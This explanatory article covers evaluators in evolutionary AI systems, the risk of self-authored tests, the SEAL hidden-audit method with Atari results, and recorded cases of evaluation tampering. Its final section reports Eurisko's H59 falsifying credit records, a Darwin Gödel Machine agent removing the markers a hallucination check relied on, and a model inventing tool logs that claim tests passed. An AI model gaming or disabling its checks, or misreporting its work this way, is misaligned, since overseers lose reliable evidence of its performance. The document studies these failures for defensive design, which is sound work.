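# Fixed fitness functions and trusted verifiers in evolutionary AI systems

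## The evolutionary loop and the part that judges it

Evolutionary AI systems improve a program by repeated trial and selection. A large language model proposes a change to the program, other software runs the changed version and measures how well it does, and the system keeps good versions as starting points for further changes. Researchers have used such loops to find mathematical constructions, to make existing code faster and, more recently, to rewrite the AI agents that do the coding. Each proposed version is a *candidate*. A candidate has to match or beat the *incumbent*, the version the system currently keeps.

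This kind of loop works only from the scores and verdicts it receives. The *evaluator* is the software that produces them, including the test data. A candidate that can alter the evaluator can rise in the ranking without doing its task any better. The designer therefore has to decide which parts of the system the loop may rewrite and which it must not be able to change.

### One turn of the loop

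For example, a programmer might have a routine that sorts lists of numbers into ascending order correctly but slowly, and want to evolve a faster one. The *fitness function*, the rule that scores each candidate for ranking, measures speed. The *verifier*, the component that accepts or rejects a candidate against stated criteria, checks that the routine returns the same numbers it received, in ascending order.

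In each turn of the loop, the system picks a stored version of the routine as the parent and sends its code to a language model, which returns an edited version. The system runs the edited routine on a set of test lists, times it with its own clock and checks every list the routine returns. Any wrong answer disqualifies the routine. If all the answers are right, the system stores the routine with its score, and faster routines are more likely to become parents later.

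```
def sort(items): ...                  # CHANGEABLE: the candidate

archive = [(original, its_score)]     # FIXED
while budget remains:                 # FIXED
    parent = pick_parent(archive)     # FIXED
    candidate = propose_edit(parent)  # FIXED here, changeable in HyperAgents
    outputs, time = run(candidate)    # FIXED
    correct = verify(outputs)         # FIXED: verifier
    score = -time                     # FIXED: fitness function
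    if correct:                       # FIXED: acceptance rule
        archive.add(candidate, score) # FIXED
return fastest(archive)               # FIXED
```

"Fixed" means that the loop cannot rewrite the line. The archive grows, but the code that writes to it stays the same. The *mutable workspace* is the set of files, prompts and tools that the loop may rewrite, and here it holds a single function. The *trusted runtime* is the fixed code that runs candidates, scores them and records the results.

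Systems differ most in what they store. The simplest rule, which Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) give in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, keeps the new candidate if the system accepts it and the current version if not. Other systems keep a whole population. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents, stores every working agent it produces, including weak ones. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that this helped, since the ancestors of their best agent include two versions that scored below their own parents.

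An evolutionary loop that keeps a population needs a rule for picking parents. HyperAgents, the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, draws them at random with weights w = s × h (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperagents*). The first factor is s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − m))), where α is the agent's score and m is the mean of the three best scores in the archive. The second is h = 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of working offspring the agent has. An agent that scores exactly m and has one working offspring gets a weight of 0.25. An agent that scores 0.1 lower and has none gets about 0.27, so the loop is slightly more likely to pick it.

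### Ranking and accepting

Suppose the original sorting routine takes 40 milliseconds to process the test lists. One candidate takes 25 milliseconds and sorts every list correctly. Another takes 1 millisecond because it returns each list unchanged. On speed alone, the candidate that does no sorting ranks first, and only the verifier excludes it. A fitness function compares candidates with each other, so it ranks one first even when all of them are bad, whereas a verifier checks each candidate separately and can reject them all.

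Designers often combine the fitness function and the verifier into one score. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary coding agent from Google DeepMind, on 67 mathematical problems. One problem is to find an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another. The obvious score counts the touching cylinders and gives minus infinity to any illegal arrangement, so the verifier is built into the fitness function as a special value. The team got faster and better results from a continuous score based on the distances between cylinders. A search needs a score that reflects small improvements, but smoothing the score can easily remove the sharp line between legal and illegal solutions that a verifier needs.

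For agents, the two jobs happen at different levels. A benchmark's tests accept or reject the agent's answer to each task, and the share of accepted answers becomes the agent's fitness score. Admission to the archive is a further check. It is lenient in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which admits a new agent if it compiles and can still edit a codebase. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats admission as a separate operation and gives some support to leniency. The highest-scoring agent did not yield the largest average improvement when evolved further in any of the four pools examined, and stricter admission sometimes threw away useful alternatives. These results concern thresholds on scores. A designer might well keep a broken sorting routine as a stepping stone, but the loop must never return it as the answer.

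Even a sound division of labour is subject to Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. If the test lists are all short, the loop will favour routines that are fast on short lists, however they perform on long ones. Zhang and colleagues class the gaming of an evaluation under this law. Georgiev and colleagues saw it in some of their runs, where AlphaEvolve, without touching the verifier's code, exploited verifiers that checked a condition such as positivity only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Fixing an evaluator prevents tampering, but the evaluator may still measure something other than what its designers wanted.

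### What "constant" can mean

An evaluator can be constant in three senses, and a system may have one of them without the others.

Candidates cannot change the evaluator. In the sorting example, the routine must not be able to change the test lists, the checking code, the clock or the archive. HyperAgents similarly lets agents edit their own code but not the evaluator or the task data.

The evaluator measures candidates itself instead of relying on what they report. If a sorting routine returned both a sorted list and the time it took, and the runtime recorded that time, a candidate could claim any speed without changing the evaluator. In the HyperAgents experiments, agents did keep records of their own performance. They wrote a tracker that saved scores to a file and a memory of which generations had done best. These records are harmless as notes for planning the next edit, because the outer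 loop measures performance itself when it picks parents. If it took scores from the agents' file instead, the agents would determine their own scores.

All candidates in a comparison face the same version of the evaluator. If one routine is timed on a fast machine and another on a slow one, their times can't be compared, even if nobody has tampered with anything. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives up some of this uniformity to save money. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, each agent first gets 10 tasks, agents that still work get 50 more, and only those that solve over 40% and rank in the archive's top two go on to 200. Two scores in the same archive can therefore be based on quite different numbers of tasks. HyperAgents also tests in stages, but it counts every task an agent did not reach as a failure. This gives all scores the same denominator but is harsh on agents that start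 badly.

In the mode of AlphaEvolve that Georgiev and colleagues mostly used, each candidate is a search procedure that has a fixed time budget and starts from the best construction found so far. Constructions from any point in the run can be compared because the same code scores them all, but the search procedures can't be, since later ones start from better constructions. Replacing the evaluator between generations causes a similar problem, and the operator has to rescore the current best candidate before comparing anything with it.

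Secrecy is a fourth property, separate from the other three. The sorting tests could be unalterable, independent of self-reports and identical for everyone, yet still be public, in which case a candidate could store the right answers. A secret test could also be alterable, if it is in a file that a candidate can overwrite without reading. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the tests stay constant but are hidden from only part of the system. Its agents do not see SWE-bench's private tests while they work on a task. Afterwards, a model that diagnoses the agent's weaknesses and decides what to change next receives those tests and their results, along with an instruction to suggest only improvements that are not specific to one issue. HyperAgents keeps a separate set of test tasks hidden from its agents and uses them only for the final evaluation. As Zhang and colleagues concede, this stops direct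 leakage but leaves agents free to game the training tasks, whose results they do see.

### What evolves, and what stays fixed

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, evolves a single function. According to Georgiev and colleagues, it handles about 10 to 20 lines of Python, optimises one metric and uses millions of samples from a small language model. The user supplies the evaluation function, which must finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. Everything except the evolving function stays fixed.

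AlphaEvolve extended the code being evolved to whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language. It needs only thousands of samples, drawn from stronger models, can optimize several metrics at once, and allows evaluations that run for hours. The role of the evaluator did not change. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues apply the system to problems where software can evaluate candidate solutions automatically, and the user typically writes the evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a use that divides the work in the same way as the sorting example. The system scores and ranks programs, and returns only the top-ranked correct ones to its database.

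"Fixed" here means unchanged during a run. People revise the set-up between runs, which can take considerable work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and reward landscapes that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

AlphaEvolve is no better at the end of a run than at the start, so Zhou and colleagues do not count its search over algorithms as the evolution of an agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine does change the agent. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs cannot be obtained in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with benchmark results. This made the idea workable, but the evaluator's results became the only justification for each rewrite, and a benchmark score guarantees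 nothing about tasks outside the benchmark.

The system starts with one simple agent, a Python codebase around a language model, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each iteration, a parent agent studies the logs of its own evaluation, receives a proposal for a new feature and adds that feature to its own code. Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One evolved feature was a workflow that makes several attempts at a task and uses another model to choose the best. This judge is inside the mutable workspace, but it is legitimate because it only chooses which answer to submit, and the benchmark still scores that answer. The language model's weights, the benchmark, the parent-selection rule and the upkeep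 of the archive all stay fixed, as does the handwritten prompt used to turn evaluation logs into a proposal.

HyperAgents makes that last item editable. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting its own code, which would not be true of an agent that got better at writing poetry. HyperAgents therefore combines the agent that does the task and the agent that proposes changes in one program, all of which the loop may rewrite. On predicting whether conferences had accepted papers, the median test score reached 0.710, against 0.0 when the proposing agent stayed as it was at the start. That gap is less dramatic than it looks, because the initial agent failed to give its answers in the required format. When the researchers moved an evolved proposing agent to a new field, grading Olympiad mathematics, it raised the score there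 by 0.620 within 50 iterations. HyperAgents also had higher medians than a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to each task by hand, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues keep the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of iterations and, in the main experiments, parent selection outside the editable program. They do this for safety, to prevent evaluation gaming and to keep runs comparable. In a side experiment they also let agents rewrite the parent-selection rule, but the evaluator stayed fixed. Agents that started with random selection averaged 0.491, compared with 0.428 when selection stayed random and 0.532 with the handwritten rule. With five runs each, none of these differences was significant. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls systems of this type "fully open-ended", which overstates how much of them can change.

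### The trusted computing base

In computer security, the *trusted computing base* is the set of hardware and software that must work correctly for a system to be secure. Only a fault inside it can defeat every protection. "Trusted" means that the system's security depends on these components, not that anyone has shown them to be correct. Engineers try to keep the base small so that people can check it.

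For the sorting loop, the base contains the test lists, the verifier, the clock, the code that isolates the candidate, the code that writes to the archive, and the underlying interpreter and operating system. Zhang and colleagues observe that every implemented system has some fixed boundary, if only its hardware, execution environment and objective. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest deliberately including an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. Such a part is needed more as the workspace widens, because an agent that can rewrite its own tools and methods has more ways to reach a check than a sorting function has. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine have tampered with a check they could reach.

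A component can be fixed without being part of the base. The language model that edits the sorting routine never changes during a run, but the correctness of the result does not depend on it. If the model writes a routine that drops half the numbers, the verifier rejects the routine, and that turn of the loop is wasted.

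## Why a system under selection should not write its own tests

An AI agent that rewrites a program often writes tests for it as well. A *self-authored test* is one that an agent writes or edits to judge its own work. These tests are harmless as working notes, but they become a problem when the evolutionary loop uses them to decide which version to keep, because it then selects the tests along with the program.

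### Optimising the program and its tests together

Let p be a *policy*, meaning the program that the agent is trying to improve, and let T be a set of tests. V_T(p) is the score, from 0 to 1, that p gets on T. If T is fixed, the loop searches for the policy with the highest score. If the agent may edit T too, the loop searches for the best pair:

```
maximise V_T(p) over both p and T
```

Suppose the agent can write a test set that every policy passes. With those tests, V_T(p) = 1 for every p, and no pair of policy and test set can score higher. A policy that does nothing then scores as well as the best policy, so selection puts no pressure on p.

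The problem also exists in a milder form, well before the tests become empty. Say the agent replaces the policy p and tests T with p′ and T′. The change in score has two parts:

```
V_T′(p′) − V_T(p)  =  [V_T′(p′) − V_T′(p)]  +  [V_T′(p) − V_T(p)]
                       change in the policy     change in the tests
```

The loop measures only the total change in score, which combines the change in the policy with the change in the tests. If the new policy is worse by 0.05 and the new tests are easier by 0.10, the score rises by 0.05 and the loop records an improvement. Running both policies on the new tests removes the difference in test difficulty. But the agent also chose the new tests, and they may happen to suit the new policy.

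Once the score reaches 1, every candidate that passes its own tests ties with the incumbent. The loop then accepts good and bad edits alike, so it can lose its earlier gains.

This argument does not predict what a particular language model will do. A model may well keep writing demanding tests because of its training or instructions, but the result then depends on the model's existing tendencies, and the selection step adds nothing.

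### Failure without cheating

An agent does not have to intend any of this. Suppose it writes both the sorting routine from the earlier example and the tests for it. If it tests only lists that are already in order, a routine that returns each list unchanged passes. If it loosens the check so that only the first number has to be right, a routine that finds the smallest number and ignores the rest passes. If it wrongly believes that sorting should remove duplicates, it writes a routine that drops repeated numbers and a test that expects them to be gone. Asking the agent to check its work more carefully will not expose that mistake, because it based both the routine and the test on the same belief.

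*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists the same routes: easier samples, lower thresholds, tests that cover only local cases, and assumptions that the tests share with the policy. It distinguishes these from ordinary reward hacking, in which the agent exploits a fixed verifier. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also warns that when a system revises its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the score measures.

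Empty checks can also go unnoticed for a long time. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) examined a gate on their own company's platform, where a language model scored the diversity of training data. The model was instructed to penalise data dominated by a few sources. In the deployed setting, it gave a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data was, and reported no error. People had built the gate, and no agent had tampered with it. They assumed it worked because it always returned a score.

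### The information limit

Guo and colleagues also give a general limit on any gate that relies only on what the agent can see. Such a gate can wrongly reject a change that does no harm, with probability α, or accept a harmful one, with probability β. Let P₊ be the probability distribution of the visible evidence when the change is harmless or helpful, and P₋ the distribution when it is harmful.

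A gate amounts to a set R of evidence on which it rejects. The probability of a false rejection is the probability that evidence about a good change falls in R. The probability of a false acceptance is the probability that evidence about a harmful change falls outside R. So:

```
α = P₊(R)
β = 1 − P₋(R)
α + β = 1 − [P₋(R) − P₊(R)]  ≥  1 − TV(P₊, P₋)
```

TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. "The evidence falls in R" is one such event, so the bracket cannot exceed TV, and the inequality follows. A gate that uses random choices is an average of gates like this one, so the same limit applies. The result is standard in statistics, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) gives the stronger result that the smallest achievable sum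 of the two errors is exactly 1 − TV.

For example, suppose the only evidence is whether the agent's own tests pass. Good changes pass 60% of the time and harmful ones 40%, so the distance is 0.2. A gate that accepts whatever passes rejects 40% of the good changes and accepts 40% of the harmful ones. These error rates add up to 0.8, and no gate using this evidence can have a lower total, so at least one of the two rates must be 0.4 or higher. A gate that rejects only 10% of the good changes, for instance, must accept at least 70% of the harmful ones.

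The risk of accepting a harmful change grows over many rounds. If ten harmful candidates each have an independent 40% chance of getting through, the gate stops all ten only about 0.6% of the time. If the tests always pass, good and harmful changes have the same pass rate. The distance between the two rates is then 0, and the gate does no better than one that doesn't use the test results.

The limit is easy to overstate because it depends on the distance, and the inequality does not give the size of that distance for a real agent. Some self-authored tests separate good changes from bad ones quite well. The same inequality also applies to external gates, so an outside test helps only if it distinguishes changes that the visible evidence does not. Guo and colleagues make both points, and add that the limit does not show their remedy to be minimal or unique.

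What the agent sees includes the policy's code. An ideal reader who also knew the exact deployment conditions could work out from the code which of two policies is better. For that reader, the distance would be 1 and the limit would not apply. The limit applies when the deployment conditions are unknown, because the same edit may help under some conditions and harm under others. It also applies when the gate uses only a summary, such as the score on the agent's tests.

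Even with complete information, no gate that always returns a decision can accept exactly the true improvements among all possible programs, as Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. Their proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Limiting running time and the number of proposals restores the guarantees, but only for the score measured within those limits. Moser and colleagues also construct a chain of updates in which that score rises at every step while true performance falls. These results apply whether or not the agent controls the gate, so the argument for taking tests away from the agent needs evidence about real agents.

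### Ten rounds of Atari

Guo and colleagues had language models write programs that play the Atari games Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. The approach comes from *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026), which uses the name "heuristic learning" for a process in which a coding agent improves readable code instead of a neural network's weights.

Each run began with a weak policy and a set of tests, and lasted ten rounds. In each round, the model read the current policy, the tests, their output and any earlier verdicts. It then submitted new versions of the policy and the tests. The tests produced a self-score between 0 and 1, usually the share of tests passed.

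The researchers measured the true score separately by running the final policy on five hidden random seeds, with six complete games per seed, and averaging the points. The agent never saw these games or their results. The hidden games also behaved slightly differently from the ones the agent knew, for instance by sometimes repeating the previous action. Guo and colleagues use the term *verifier-deployment gap* for cases where the self-score stays high while the true score is low, falls or does not recover.

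They first ran seven models with no gate at all, so that every submission replaced the one before it. All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70. In 15 of them, the final policy did worse than random play. GPT-5.5 gave itself full marks on every game:

| Game | Random play | Human player | GPT-5.5, true score | GPT-5.5, self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
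| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 271.8 | 1.00 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 879.0 | 1.00 |

Its Seaquest policy scored no points, and its Pong policy got the lowest possible result. Its Breakout policy had the same self-score but scored more than four times as much as random play. The self-scores also did not rank the models correctly. On Ms. Pac-Man, Gemini-3-Flash had the highest true score of the seven models, 1,572.3, and the lowest self-score, 0.81.

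Some of these agents never found a working policy, and their tests did not detect the failure. Others found one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a true score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its self-test pass rate stayed near 1.00. Such drift is expected once the self-score cannot rise any further.

Guo and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to destroy good strategies, while stronger ones are more stable but misjudge the deployment conditions. The claim about weaker models is doubtful. In a later Breakout comparison, GPT-5.5 lost 9.5 points between its best and final policies, while the much weaker MiniMax-M2.7 lost only 2.3, largely because it had made few gains in the first place.

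### The sealed audit

The proposed remedy is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. It adds a hidden test, the *audit*, which the agent can neither write nor inspect. The audit is ordinary code that plays the game and averages the score, with no second language model and no human judge. Its games are separate from those used in training, in the agent's tests and in the final evaluation. One round works as follows:

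1. The agent submits a new policy and new tests. If they fail basic validity checks, SEAL rejects them and keeps the incumbent.
2. SEAL runs the agent's tests and logs the self-score, which has no say in the verdict.
3. SEAL plays the audit games with the incumbent policy, which gives an average score b, and with the candidate, which gives c.
4. It calculates an allowance for noise, δ = max(δ_min, ρ|b|), where δ_min is a fixed minimum and ρ is a fraction of the incumbent's score.
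5. It accepts the candidate if c ≥ b − δ. Otherwise it restores both the incumbent policy and the incumbent tests.
6. It tells the agent "accept" or "reject" and nothing else.

For instance, with ρ = 0.1 and δ_min = 1, an incumbent that scores 14.2 has an allowance of 1.42, so a candidate must score at least 12.78. The absolute value in the formula matters for games such as Pong, where scores can be negative, and the fixed minimum matters when the incumbent scores close to zero.

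The rule blocks clear regressions but doesn't require progress. It also compares each candidate only with the incumbent, so small losses can accumulate. With ρ = 0.1, ten successive accepted candidates that each lose the full 10% allowed would reduce the audit score to about 35% of its original value. A designer could prevent this by also comparing candidates with the best version so far.

SEAL depends on four design conditions. The audit is exogenous, meaning the system fixes its games and their dynamics, so the agent cannot choose easy ones. The audit is also confidential, so the agent cannot tailor a policy to it. The agent gets only one bit of feedback, which keeps the audit score from becoming a new target. Updates are conservative, so a candidate that clearly regresses never becomes the starting point for the next round. Each verdict still reveals a little about the hidden test, which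 limits how often a loop can reuse it.

Guo and colleagues compared SEAL with several alternatives on Breakout to find out which of these features matter. One allowed the agent to make its tests stricter but never weaker. Another required the candidate to beat a trivial baseline, which is meant to expose empty tests. A third, the self-test gate, restored the accepted policy and tests after a rejection, as SEAL does, but used the agent's own tests to decide whether to accept a candidate. The last was a version of SEAL that showed the agent the numerical audit scores. The table gives the mean true score after ten rounds across three runs with different seeds, plus or minus half the difference between the best and worst runs.

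| Model | No gate | Stricter tests only | Beat a baseline | Self-test gate | SEAL | SEAL, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
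| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | timed out | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

SEAL has the highest mean for every model, although it ties for first on DeepSeek. Both rules that constrain the agent's tests did worse than no gate for four of the six models. Neither checks whether the new policy is worse than the old one. An agent can make its tests stricter on cases that do not matter, and almost any policy beats a trivial baseline.

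### How far to trust these results

Each cell has only three runs, and the ranges are wide. The reported half-ranges put bounds on the individual runs. For Doubao, the best run without a gate scored at least 31, and the worst run with SEAL scored at most 18. At least one run without a gate also beat one with SEAL for DeepSeek and for MiniMax. Gemini is the only model for which the figures guarantee that every SEAL run beat every run without a gate. Still, SEAL came out ahead for all six models, which gives the result some weight, because that would happen only about once in 64 times if SEAL made no difference.

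The case for hiding the audit scores is weaker. Revealing them made no difference for DeepSeek and little for Gemini, whereas Doubao's mean fell from 35.1 to 12.7. Doubao accounts for about 60% of the total difference between the two columns, and its SEAL runs varied more than any others in the table. Even with the scores revealed, five of the six models did better than with no gate. Guo and colleagues' claim that confidentiality is an important part of SEAL is plausible in theory, but these runs do not establish it. The agent did not see the audit games themselves in any of these conditions.

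The external audit may account for only a small part of the benefit. The runs in the table did not all use the same number of proposals, so Guo and colleagues ran a further pilot on Breakout with four models and equal numbers of proposals. The average true score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with the self-test gate and 15.4 with SEAL. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came with the self-test gate, which relied on the agent's own tests and restored the incumbent after a rejection. The external audit added 1.5 points on average, and for DeepSeek the self-test gate scored slightly higher than SEAL, at 16.4 against 16.2.

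All three set-ups reached similar peaks, but the average loss between the peak and the final policy was 6.9 points without a gate, 0.5 with the self-test gate and 0.4 with SEAL. This fits the researchers' explanation that the gain comes from not overwriting good policies. It fits less well with the claim that self-authored tests are of no use for accepting changes. Scores also varied widely between the main experiment and the pilot. GPT-5.5 with the self-test gate rose from 7.2 to 19.9, while MiniMax with SEAL fell from 13.5 to 2.5. With differences this large, a gap of 1.5 points is weak evidence about the value of an external audit.

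Independent evidence supports keeping the incumbent. Wang and Qi changed the instructions of customer-service agents and then tried to undo the changes. Restoring a saved copy brought back the old behaviour, to within normal variation between runs. When they had a system write a new undo, all three attempts left the agent measurably different from the original. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a study of agents that write control code for robots, found that edits made without a check for regressions lowered test success on one benchmark. On a second benchmark, though, choosing versions by their results on the training tasks alone led to gains on unseen tests. Those training results came from simulated trials, so even this simple form of selection used evidence that the agent had not written.

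SEAL also did well on other games, all of them Atari. Across four models and three games, it had a higher true score than runs without a gate in nine of twelve comparisons, tied in two and lost narrowly in one. DeepSeek's score on Ms. Pac-Man rose from 204 to 1,092, and GPT-5.5's on Space Invaders from 272 to 640. Other gains were tiny compared with the spread, such as GPT-5.5's rise from 779 ± 320 to 801 ± 410 on Ms. Pac-Man. (The table of runs without a gate gives 879 for what appears to be the same result.) Both ties were on Pong, where DeepSeek and MiniMax stayed at the lowest possible score, so the audit had no good policy to preserve. The comparison leaves out Seaquest, where GPT-5.5 had scored zero.

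Atari games are also an easy case for an external audit, because the game supplies an exact score and needs few resources to run. In many real tasks, getting a trustworthy score is the hard part. Even in Breakout, the audit made mistakes. In a longer run with DeepSeek, SEAL accepted two early policies and then rejected all 19 later ones. The second accepted policy raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the true score from 17.6 to 13.8. The later candidates all scored far lower on the audit, so the true score stayed at 13.8. Guo and colleagues describe the audit as a proxy based on a limited sample, which reduces large regressions but does not guarantee steady improvement.

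The experiment also does not show why the agents' tests failed. The final evaluation changed the behaviour of the games in ways the agents could not observe, and a human who knew nothing of those changes might have written equally misleading tests. To separate the effect of authorship from that of missing information, the researchers would need another condition in which an independent author writes the tests with the same information as the agents. Without it, the results show that these agents' self-scores were poor evidence of deployment performance, but not how much of that was due to the agents judging their own work.

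### What self-authored tests are good for

One objection is that programmers routinely write tests for their own code, and that agents benefit from doing the same. The evidence partly supports this. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), which examines how agents fix real software issues, notes that the tests agents write can reveal edge cases and help locate faults, but that a wrong expectation in a test can misdirect the repair.

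Weng had far better results on Breakout than any in the SEAL experiments. A coding agent based on GPT-5.4 wrote a policy that reached the maximum score of 864 points. The agent maintained its own regression tests, video replays and experiment logs, but it could also see the real game score. At 387 points, its policy returned the ball reliably but had sent it into a repeating path that cleared no more bricks. If the agent had written a test of how accurately the paddle met the ball, the policy would have passed. The stalled score showed that something was wrong, the replay helped the agent find the cause, and a fix raised the score to 507. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, including in the rules of the games and the amount of trial and error. Still, Weng's agent had an external measure that showed whether its own tests measured the right thing, and the Atari agents in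 the SEAL experiments did not.

SEAL leaves the agent's tests in place for the same reason. The agent can still write and run them and use the results to plan its next edit, but those results no longer determine what the system keeps. In the sorting example, the agent might write a test for lists with repeated numbers and use it to find and fix a bug, but whether the new routine replaces the old one depends on the runtime's own lists.

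An evaluator can also use machine-written tests if the agent under selection cannot change them. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write a verifier for each task before any attempt at it existed, so no attempt could influence its own test and the joint maximisation described above could not arise. The team compared the verifiers' verdicts with those of the benchmarks' official verifiers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agreement ranged from 0.16 to 0.79, although every set-up used the same language model. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the team's own system, Veritas, reached only 0.47, and adding its methods to another coding agent, Claude Code, raised agreement from 0.24 to 0.59. These figures count a missing verdict as an error. When the agents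 did deliver a verifier, its errors were mostly rejections of correct work.

Rejecting correct work slows a loop down but doesn't corrupt it, so verifiers of this kind could be useful where no official test exists. They are not accurate enough to trust unchecked, and a model that writes both the verifier and the solution may still make the same mistake in both. The Veritas team used a loop to improve its own system, keeping an edit only if agreement with the official verdicts rose on a separate set of tasks. Four of the 32 rounds produced such an edit.

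## Recorded cases of agents altering their own evaluation

The Atari agents were allowed to rewrite their own tests. Other systems interfered with their evaluation in ways their designers had not foreseen or had explicitly forbidden. An early case is Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University from 1976.

### A heuristic that took credit

Eurisko searched for new concepts in fields such as number theory, chip design and a wargame about fleets of spaceships. It also searched for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program represented each heuristic as a record with named slots. The Worth slot held a number from 0 to 1,000 that reflected how useful the heuristic had been. Other things being equal, Eurisko preferred to run heuristics with a higher Worth, and heuristics could create, modify and delete one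 another. Worth therefore acted as a fitness score, with the heuristics as candidates. Another slot recorded who had created each concept. The journalist George Johnson reports that at first these slots all contained Lenat's name, and that the names of heuristics gradually filled more of them.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat at first could not see why it scored so highly. After monitoring it closely, he found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. H59 could raise its Worth by falsifying the records that went into the calculation, without changing the calculation itself.

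Lenat found this kind of manipulation particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguards he added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify, which was effectively a trusted runtime.

In a second incident, during an experiment, Eurisko produced a heuristic according to which all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. The incident ended by luck, because this heuristic was one of the first that the program eliminated.

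### Removing the markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a similar case about four decades later. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used it to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the language model that powered its agents. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, notes in its announcement *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented log becomes part of the model's input, so the agent later proceeds as if its changes had passed the tests.

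To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. A checking function then searched the model's own text for these markers, which would appear there only if the model had imitated a tool call. Each new agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks. It could earn up to one point per task for avoiding invented calls and, if it avoided them, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking functions from them.

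The run lasted 150 iterations and produced two promising agents. Node 96 scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and then tried ways of handling invented calls, such as deleting them from the output. Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. It had replaced the lines that wrote the markers with a structured record of each tool's name, input and result. The model then had no markers in the log to copy, so its invented calls presumably contained none, and the checking function could not detect them.

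A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which makes it look like routine cleanup. The edit does not show whether the model meant to defeat the check. The loop would have rewarded it either way, because node 114 scored higher than node 96 and so, on score alone, was the better parent.

Sakana AI credits the discovery to the system's archive, which preserves every change and the agent it came from. The researchers could compare node 114 with its parent and see that the markers were missing. Hiding the checking functions also helped, since Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of cheating more often when agents could read them. But it was not enough, because the functions relied on evidence that the candidate's own code produced. H59 exploited the same weakness in Eurisko.

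### Classifying edits

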